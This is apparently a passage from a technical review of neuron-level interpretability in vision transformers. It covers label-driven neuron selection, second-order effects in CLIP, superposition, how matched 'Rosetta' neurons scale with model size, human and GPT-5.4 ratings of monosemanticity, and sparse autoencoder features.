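MAE-B/16, a version of MAE fine-tuned on labels, depended far more on the selected neurons than ViT-B/16 did. Removing them did 11 times as much damage, even though the model's average joint score was only 0.0095, against 0.41 for ViT-B/16. This is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of contribution. When the researchers scored neurons individually, the distribution of influential neurons over the layers in one model was almost the reverse of that in the other.

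#### Patterns that the labels could produce

The method uses the true label to choose neurons, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. Doubling a neuron that raises the probability of the correct answer will tend to improve accuracy, but the model couldn't do this by itself because choosing the neuron requires the correct answer. Selecting the most active neurons doesn't use the label, and neither does the formula for Influence Pattern, a third method also tested, so these comparisons favour the joint score.

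The same problem affects the patterns across classes. In most layers, a few neurons appeared much more often than the others across the 50 validation images of each class, and similar classes tended to share these neurons. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses particular neurons for particular classes.

Part of this pattern would arise even if the images had nothing in common. Consider the last block, and leave out the final normalisation. The gradient for a hidden neuron at the class token is

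$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_k} = p_c\left(w_k \cdot e_c - \sum_j p_j\,(w_k \cdot e_j)\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The product $w_k \cdot e_c$ depends only on the neuron and the label. It is the same for every image labelled "elephant", including one that shows a bus. If two classes have similar embeddings, they will also favour similar neurons.

The joint score strengthens this effect, because it can select a neuron that isn't active at all. Suppose the neurons chosen in earlier layers have values that add up to 10 and gradients that add up to 0.05. The method must now choose between two neurons in the next layer:

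| Neuron | Value on this image | Gradient | Joint score if chosen | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 | 10 × 0.07 = 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.01 | 11 × 0.06 = 0.66 | 0.01 |

It selects neuron A, although removing A would change nothing. The gradient determines the outcome, and in the last block the gradient depends heavily on the label.

In earlier blocks, the gradient passes through attention and other neurons, so it depends more on the image. If images of a class still share influential neurons there, the label alone is less likely to be the explanation. The large drops in accuracy also show that many of the selected neurons are active and important. But the paper doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of the image.

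A simple control would be to run the search on elephant pictures with the label "bus". The pattern would come from the label if the search selected the usual bus neurons, and from the pictures if it still selected many of the elephant neurons. Shuffling the labels of all the images would give a chance level for how many neurons the images of a class share.

The paper's pruning experiment has a similar problem. The researchers used 40 images of each class to find its five most important neurons in each layer. They then set all the other hidden neurons to zero and tested the model on the remaining ten images. With 60 of its 36,864 hidden neurons left, the model labelled 54.1% of these images correctly. However, the researchers kept a different set of neurons for each class, so they had to know the correct class of every test image before pruning. Keeping neurons that support "elephant" may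 bias the model towards that label whatever the picture shows.

Keeping the most active neurons for each class instead gave accuracy almost as high, at 53.2%. The small difference suggests that much of the result doesn't depend on finding the most influential neurons. A fairer test would use one set of neurons for all classes, or measure how often a model with only its elephant neurons also labels buses as elephants.

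### What a neuron contributes, and what its loss costs

Later layers can hide a neuron's contribution by making up for its loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, separated these two things. CLIP classifies an image by turning it into a vector and finding the class whose description, such as "A photo of a dog", has the most similar vector. A hidden neuron can affect the image's vector in several ways:

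- The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the class token, carried straight to the output. In CLIP, the direct effects of the MLPs are nearly the same for every image.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's values with their averages and lets all later layers respond.
- The second-order effect is what later attention layers carry from the neuron to the class token and then straight to the output.

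Leaving out normalisation, the second-order effect of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is

$$\phi_k(x) = \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_i h_k^i\,a_i \,\bigl(w_k V P\bigr)$$

The first sum covers every attention head in the later layers. A head is one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel. $h_k^i$ is the neuron's value at token $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight that the head gives this token when it updates the class token. $V$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, and $P$ maps the result into the space that images and descriptions share. The formula includes the matrix that researchers leave out when they compare output vectors directly with class embeddings.

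In two tests of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the hidden neurons in layer 9 with their averages. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' values and let later layers respond, but 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects and kept everything else unchanged. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a loss.

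The lower figure reflects how much the intact model relies on what these neurons contribute through attention. The higher figure shows how well the model does without them, so it is the better guide to whether the model needs them. Part of the difference may also be an artefact, because removing one contribution while keeping all the others creates combinations that never occur in a normal run.

#### Effects on few images but several concepts

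Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's second-order effect with its average except on the images where the effect was largest, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. This is selective, but 2% of ImageNet's validation set is 1,000 images, as many as in 20 classes, so a neuron this selective could still have a significant effect on images from several unrelated classes.

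Each neuron's second-order effect points mostly in one direction in CLIP's shared image-text space, so the researchers could describe it as a weighted sum of words or short texts. For one neuron in layer 9, the words with the largest weights included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", while the top image descriptions included a stretch limousine and a suit with pinstripes. Superposition could explain such combinations. A few words leave out much of a neuron's effect, since the researchers needed about 128 texts per neuron to bring the model's accuracy close to its original level.

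They then used these descriptions to predict the model's mistakes. For example, to make CLIP misclassify pictures of dogs as deer, they selected 100 neurons that strongly affect how it distinguishes the two. They collected words associated with these neurons and had an image generator add the corresponding objects to pictures of dogs. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons and 6.3 when they derived the words from indirect effects. For the other four pairs of classes, the success rate was 5–8%. The experiment tested groups of neurons, not individual ones, but it shows that the neurons' unrelated associations can change CLIP's answers.

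Neurons that support a class also tend to be active where the object is. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose effects aligned most closely, in either direction, with a class name, and averaged their activity at each patch to make a map. Thresholding this map correctly labelled 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested. We would expect this if the neurons respond to the object itself. But most of the pictures have one main object, so neurons that respond to any prominent object might produce similar maps. Repeating the test with the neurons for a wrong class would show how much the result depends on the class.

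### How many neurons recognition depends on

Ablation experiments suggest that some sets of neurons in vision transformers matter far more than others, but also that these models have a great deal of redundancy. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced sets of connected units that represent a visual concept. Removing these sets from transformer models lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units.

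The paper measures accuracy instead of the change in the class score because layer normalisation can hide changes in the score. For instance, if removing neurons shrinks a token vector without changing its direction, normalisation restores its size. A researcher who measures only how much the score falls could therefore underestimate or overestimate what a neuron does.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found more redundancy in InstructBLIP, a model that produces text about images. Its vision encoder, a vision transformer, has 239,616 neurons, and the researchers had to switch off between 8% and 26% of them before the model failed to perceive objects, including 20,000 for dogs. In the Q-Former, a smaller module that passes information from the encoder to the language model, switching off 70 of 9,216 neurons was enough to cause a similar failure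 for dogs. The Q-Former may have less redundancy because all the information about the image has to pass through it.

A neuron can change the output even if the model can do without it. Researchers can find such neurons by steering, which means setting a unit's value by hand and observing how the output changes. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compared single neurons in layer 11 of CLIP with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features, the neurons could steer the output towards only about 50 of 5,000 words, while the features reached about 550. Some neurons had as strong an effect as the features, but they were much rarer.

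This supports the view that only a minority of neurons have a clear meaning for the output. However, the gap may partly reflect the larger number of features. The researchers examined 12,000 features in one test, while a layer of a ViT this size has only a few thousand hidden neurons. We would expect a larger set of units to reach more words even if each unit were no easier to steer.

#### Measuring response and influence together

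We can test more directly whether influence and selectivity go together by picking influential neurons and examining their responses. *ReMem* (2025), a paper about fine-tuning vision transformers, shows the ten hidden neurons with the most influence on the output in one of the top MLPs. The images for each neuron seem to come from similar classes, and the researchers suggest that one such neuron may be enough to recognise them. We would hope to find neurons like this if selective neurons help with recognition. But ten neurons chosen for their influence can't show how many selective neurons have little influence.

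Answering that question by removing every neuron separately would take a long time. At 20 minutes per run through ImageNet's validation set, 36,864 runs would take about 512 days. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each unit with its mean. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which studies how pruning affects a vision transformer, uses it to select 50 hidden neurons in the last block for each class, with the score

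$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}\,(h_u - \bar h_u)\right|$$

Here $z_c$ is the class score before the model turns it into a probability, $h_u$ is the neuron's value and $\bar h_u$ is its mean. A neuron that has the same value for every image scores zero, however active it is, which avoids the problem with choosing the most active neurons. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that lowers the class score can also qualify.

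For each of these influential neurons, the paper then measures how well its value at the class token separates the class from other images:

$$D(u) = \max\{A_u,\ 1 - A_u\}$$

where $A_u$ is the AUC. A neuron that is reliably less active for elephants scores as high as one that is reliably more active, since the model can use either. The paper also measures how the neuron's strongest activity is distributed over the classes, which the AUC can't show.

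Repeating these measurements on all hidden neurons, not just the 50 most influential, would show how often selectivity and influence occur together. A researcher could then separately remove two groups of neurons that are equally selective for elephants, one with high estimated influence and the other with low estimated influence. If elephant recognition changed only when the first group was removed, selectivity alone wouldn't be enough to identify the neurons the model uses.

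## Why do many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and does model size change that?

A network can tell classes apart without dedicating a neuron to any of them, because each class can activate a different combination of neurons. Some neurons also have to respond to several features when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Larger vision transformers still seem to have these mixed neurons. The best evidence so far suggests that as models grow, a shrinking share of their neurons becomes more selective, while the rest respond to more of a mixture.

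### Six classes with four neurons

If a layer has four neurons and each class activates exactly two of them, the layer can give six classes different codes, because there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four.

| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
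| Mushroom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for elephants, fish and buses, which have little in common. Every neuron is active for three of the six classes. Its highest class mean is 1, and the mean of the other five classes is 2/5 = 0.4, so its class selectivity index is

$$\frac{1 - 0.4}{1 + 0.4} = 0.43$$

This is less than half the maximum of 1, yet the layer separates the classes perfectly. A classifier that adds the activations of the two neurons in each class's code gives the correct class a score of 2 and every other class 0 or 1.

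Longer codes save even more neurons. Thirteen neurons with six active at a time have 1,716 possible codes, enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas 13 specialised neurons could cover only 13. Each neuron takes part in almost half of the 1,716 codes.

The drawback appears when a picture shows two things. An elephant next to a mushroom, a fish next to a violin, and a dog on a bus each activate all four neurons, so the classifier can't tell the three pictures apart. A shared code therefore works better when the classes rarely appear together.

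### Why rare features share neurons

The four neurons are a small example of superposition because they represent six features. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition by training a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When features were often present together, the network kept only the two most important ones. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them.

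Two numbers can hold five features if the features point in five directions, 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point extends in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present and its value is 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1.

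This fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. They partly cancel out, so each gives a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gives 0.62. After the subtraction, the network detects feature 2, which isn't in the picture, and misses the two that are.

Such collisions are common for frequent features and uncommon for rare ones. If two independent features each appear in half of all images, half of the images with the first also contain the second, but if each appears in 1% of images, only 1% do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent or especially important ones may need directions that overlap less with others. The theory assumes that each concept is rarely present and that there are far more concepts than neurons, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*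 (2024).

ImageNet fits both assumptions quite well. Each label applies to about one image in 1,000, and the model has to distinguish many colours, textures, parts and backgrounds as well as the 1,000 classes. The channel in ViT-B/16 that responds to both killer whales and figs would cause few mistakes, because hardly any photograph shows both.

Neurons can share only a limited number of features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Adler and Shavit, who proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing $m$ outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. Storing features takes far fewer. Hidden neurons compute new features, so the stricter limit applies to them, but it still allows far more features than neurons.

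A neuron can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, one neuron could respond to the sum of two features and another to their difference, so that both neurons respond to both features. *Spectral Superposition* also notes that polysemanticity can be a stable result of training even when good performance doesn't require it.

### Neurons that recur across models

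If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, larger models might have more neurons that each respond to one thing. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026). They focused on hidden neurons that have a close counterpart in another, independently trained model. An earlier paper, *Rosetta Neurons*, found such neurons across image classifiers, CLIP, MAE and image generators, and named them Rosetta neurons.

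Dravid and colleagues looked for Rosetta neurons by pairing each vision model with a similarly sized diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise. The diffusion model generated 50,000 images, spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, which the vision model then processed. The researchers left out the class token and resampled the patch activations so that both models had values at the same positions in each image. They then computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, over all positions in all images.

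Neurons $u$ and $v$ match if each is the other's best counterpart:

$$v = \arg\max_{v'} \mathrm{corr}(u, v'), \qquad u = \arg\max_{u'} \mathrm{corr}(u', v)$$

For example, neuron 17 in the first model might correlate best with neuron 5 in the second, at 0.6. If neuron 5 correlates more strongly with neuron 90 in the first model, at 0.7, neuron 17 has no match. There is no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak.

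The vision models came from three families, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, and had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 hidden neurons. In each family, the number of matched neurons followed a power law:

$$\text{matched neurons} = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the average number of hidden neurons in the two models, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have about 3 to 5 times as many matched ones ($10^{0.5} = 3.2$ and $10^{0.7} = 5.0$), and their share of all neurons would be about a third to a half as large.

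The curves fit the data very closely ($R^2$ around 0.99), but each is fitted to only three to five points, and a line with two adjustable parameters will often fit three points well. The models also differed in family as well as size, since the smaller comparisons used one family of diffusion models and the two largest used two others.

Several controls suggest that the matches are real. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with size. Shuffling the image positions for one of two trained models, so that its activations no longer corresponded to the other's, left only about 20 to 100 matches. Counting two neurons as a match when each was among the other's several best counterparts produced more matches but similar exponents. The generated images were a reasonable substitute for photographs. In a comparison of OpenCLIP with DINOv2, they yielded about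 93% as many matches as real photographs, and the two sets of matches overlapped by roughly 0.8 (shared matches divided by all matches in either set).

DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of matched neurons didn't rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training pushes intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. The power law may therefore depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

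#### A budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how a network divides a limited capacity among its features. The features are ranked by importance, and feature $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the ratio of the variation that the feature causes in its best neuron to the variation from everything else in that neuron. If the feature accounts for three quarters of the variation, the score is 3.

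The network chooses the scores that solve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1 + s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy feature helps a lot at first, but further cleaning helps less and less. The total available isolation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The solution is

$$s_r = \max\left\{\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\ 0\right\}$$

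and the cutoff $r_0$ grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. Features ranked below the cutoff get no neuron in which they stand out. The table shows what happens with $\beta = 2$ when the number of neurons quadruples, which doubles the cutoff from 100 to 200.

| Rank of the feature | Isolation score before | Isolation score after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.78 |
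| 250 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature needs a score of 3 to produce a match between models, quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the number of matched neurons, from 50 to 100. The number of matches therefore grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 0.5. Features that already had clean neurons get even cleaner ones, while the model adds many less important features that share the remaining neurons. The researchers call this split between cleaner and more mixed neurons the neuron polarization effect.

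The model shows how a bigger network can have both more clean neurons and more mixed ones, but it assumes that features outnumber neurons at every network size. It also predicts the exponent only when given a value for $\beta$, and the values of about 1.4 to 2 are inferred from the observed exponents. Simulated networks reproduced the predicted exponents, but these networks used isolation scores taken from the formula, so the simulations test the matching method more than the theory.

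### Asking GPT-5.4 whether a neuron responds to one thing

To test the predicted split, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the 20 images with the highest average activation for each neuron tested, along with maps of where the neuron was active. They asked it whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, they tested five separate sets of 100 matched neurons and five of 100 unmatched ones.

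As OpenCLIP models got larger, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of matched neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern. With 500 neurons in each group, chance could shift any of these percentages by about 4 points in either direction.

The researchers checked the method in two ways. First, they varied the number of images shown to GPT-5.4 from 2 to 50. With more images, the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained stable. Second, they had GPT-5.4 predict how random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 would respond to ten new images. Five were the images that activated the neuron most strongly after its top 20, and five were chosen at random from the half that activated it less.

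| Measure | GPT-5.4 (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| Recall | 69.8 | 50.0 |
| F1 score | 76.4 | 48.7 |

GPT-5.4 clearly learned something about the neurons from their strongest images, but this doesn't confirm that its verdicts were correct. It could describe a neuron as responding to "killer whales and figs", predict all ten new images correctly, and still be wrong about whether the neuron is monosemantic. The five strong test images also come from the top of the neuron's range, like the first 20, so the test doesn't cover moderate responses.

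#### Monosemantic doesn't mean class-selective

GPT-5.4 was instructed to accept textures, shapes and colours, such as striped patterns, as single features. A neuron that responds to stripes would therefore count as monosemantic, even though it responds to zebras, tigers, picket fences and deckchairs. If the share of monosemantic neurons grows, those neurons could all be ones that respond to textures and shapes.

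A polysemantic neuron can still be class-selective. For example, a neuron that responds only to killer whales and figs is strongly selective for two classes out of 1,000. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how broadly one defines a feature. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which looks monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if each species is a separate feature.

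Even if we accept the verdicts, a larger model may have a smaller share of monosemantic neurons overall, because most of its neurons are unmatched. The number of matched neurons grows with an exponent of about 0.6, but the following percentages are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Matched neurons | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Monosemantic share of matched neurons | 60% | 80% |
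| Monosemantic share of unmatched neurons | 30% | 20% |
| Monosemantic neurons in total | 13,200 | 132,000 |
| Share of all neurons | 33% | 22% |

The larger model has ten times as many monosemantic neurons, but they make up a smaller share of its neurons.

### Do people find units in larger models easier to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models or larger training sets make units easier for people to understand. They thought a larger model might be able to dedicate more units to single features instead of storing the features in superposition. They randomly picked units from each of nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, including two vision transformers.

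Online workers saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and they did no better with larger models. The vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Training on 400 million captioned images instead of about one million labelled ones made no clear difference overall. In the two CLIP models, however, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in early layers.

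In the first experiment, both new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues then used less extreme images to repeat the experiment on two convolutional networks. Accuracy fell sharply, even when the stronger image came from the 99th percentile. Units that were easy at the extremes did not always stay easy, so a high score in the first experiment is weak evidence that people understood the unit's general behavior.

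Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem when they replaced the nine strongest images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what excites it. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with the weakest images.

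This changes how the models rank. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is more than 26 points above its own. A difference of a few points in the original experiment therefore can't show which model has more understandable units.

#### Whether the two results conflict

The two results can both be true because they concern different sets of neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random, and Dravid and colleagues found matches for only a minority of neurons. An improvement limited to that minority would barely affect a random sample, especially if the remaining neurons got worse.

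The model sizes hardly overlap either. The largest model in the earlier experiment had 89 million parameters, about as many as the smallest in the later one. The earlier models also differed from one another in architecture, so comparing small and large ones partly meant comparing architectures.

The tasks also differ. In the first, a person can correctly predict that a photograph of figs will excite a neuron that responds to both killer whales and figs, so polysemantic neurons can score highly. According to Colin and colleagues, a later study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human judgements with an automatic measure of image similarity. It found that differences between models came mainly from a minority of very hard units, which the researchers linked to superposition.

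A direct test would give people the same task for matched and unmatched neurons in one family of vision transformers at several sizes. It should also use moderately strong images and measure how often people are right without useful examples. Until someone runs it, the evidence that the number of cleaner neurons grows with model size rests mostly on GPT-5.4's judgements. The evidence that a typical neuron is easier to understand in a larger model is even weaker.

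### Sparse autoencoders change the unit

If features share neurons, a researcher can stop studying neurons and look for the features directly with a sparse autoencoder. For a token vector $v$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

Here $f$ contains one value per feature, and $\hat v$ is the reconstructed vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise

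$$\lVert v - \hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the largest few values of $f$.

In the four-neuron example, an elephant feature could add the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtract 1 from the sum, and set negative results to zero. Its value is 1 for elephants and 0 for the other five classes. Building one such feature for each class gives six perfectly selective features without changing the four neurons. A selective feature therefore shows that the layer's activations distinguish the class, but not that any neuron specialises in it.

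The share of units found to be selective can also depend on what counts as a unit. *IRIS* counts orientation-selective autoencoder features because single coordinates can mix orientation with other properties. The share it reports for this measure therefore applies to features in a learned dictionary, and the share for hidden neurons could differ.

#### Comparing features with coordinates

Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), trained autoencoders on a large CLIP model, using the class token after four of its layers and the model's final output. They then compared the autoencoders' features with the model's original "neurons", by which they mean the coordinates of these vectors, not the hidden neurons inside the MLPs.

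They measured monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. DINOv2 supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. The unit's values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, supply the weights $a_n$:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

(The formula in their paper divides by the number of image pairs instead. A feature active on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, so this is presumably a slip.)

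The best original coordinate in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as there were coordinates, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Even when the numbers were equal, about 90% of the features in the final layer scored higher than the original coordinates, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units.

Pach and colleagues also asked 71 people which of two sets of 16 strongest images seemed more focused on one thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their majority choice matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8.

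However, the score makes the original coordinates look worse than they may be. A coordinate has both positive and negative values, so an image with an ordinary value still gets a substantial weight. Suppose a coordinate ranges from −5 to 5 and is near 0 for most of 50,000 images. Each of those images gets a weight of about 0.5. Even if the 50 strongest images all showed koalas and had the full weight of 1, pairs of koala images would make up only about 0.0004% of the total weight, so the score would be close to the average similarity of two random images. A feature that is exactly 0 for most images avoids this problem, so part of the gap between 0.01 and 1.00 reflects how often the units are active.

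A low score for coordinates is also unsurprising, because the architecture gives the axes of the token vector no special role. Hidden neurons would be a fairer comparison. The blind ratings described earlier also favoured features over single units, and they are better evidence because they don't use this score.

With 20 features active per image, the autoencoder also reproduced only 66.8% of the variation in the activations. With one active, the features were more monosemantic, but the autoencoder reproduced only 31.3%. A layer can therefore look more monosemantic than it is, because the reconstruction omits the parts of its activations that are hard to express in a few features.

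Some features affect what a model produces. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's vision transformer to answer questions about images. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and raised the value of a feature for pencils. As the value rose, the poem became increasingly about pencils. This shows that the feature's direction affects the model's output, though the value may have been far higher than any real image would produce.

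#### How well people understand the features

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood autoencoder features in six vision transformers. They used each model's final representation and chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of images. Participants saw the images that activated each feature most strongly, maps of where it was active, and an image constructed to activate it. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active, while others described the feature in words.

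A pointing score of 50 is chance, and 100 means clicking on the most active spot. The last column shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Model | Pointing score | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S/16 | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
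| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP, also trained on captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four general-purpose models scored lower than the supervised ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. The supervised ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish an effect of size. Across the six models, features weren't significantly easier or harder to understand in models that classified images better. Confidence was also a poor guide, since people felt surest about DINOv2's features but pointed to them least accurately.

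Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand. The rank correlation between this property and the pointing score was 0.91 across the six models. The method may partly explain this, because a click suits a feature with one clear location better than a feature for a whole scene. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing a feature's strongest images may fail when the feature isn't localised. The written descriptions produced a similar ranking of the models, so clicking alone is less likely to explain the result, but both groups relied on the same images and maps.

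Sparse autoencoders therefore don't guarantee features that people can understand, and neither of these studies tested whether the features are class-selective. To compare them with neurons, a researcher could train an autoencoder with 3,072 features on the 3,072 hidden neurons of one block, then measure the AUC and precision of every feature and neuron for each class. If the autoencoder had more features than the block has neurons, the comparison would favour the autoencoder. For example, an autoencoder 64 times as wide as CLIP's 1,024 coordinates has 65,536 features, or about 65 for every ImageNet class.
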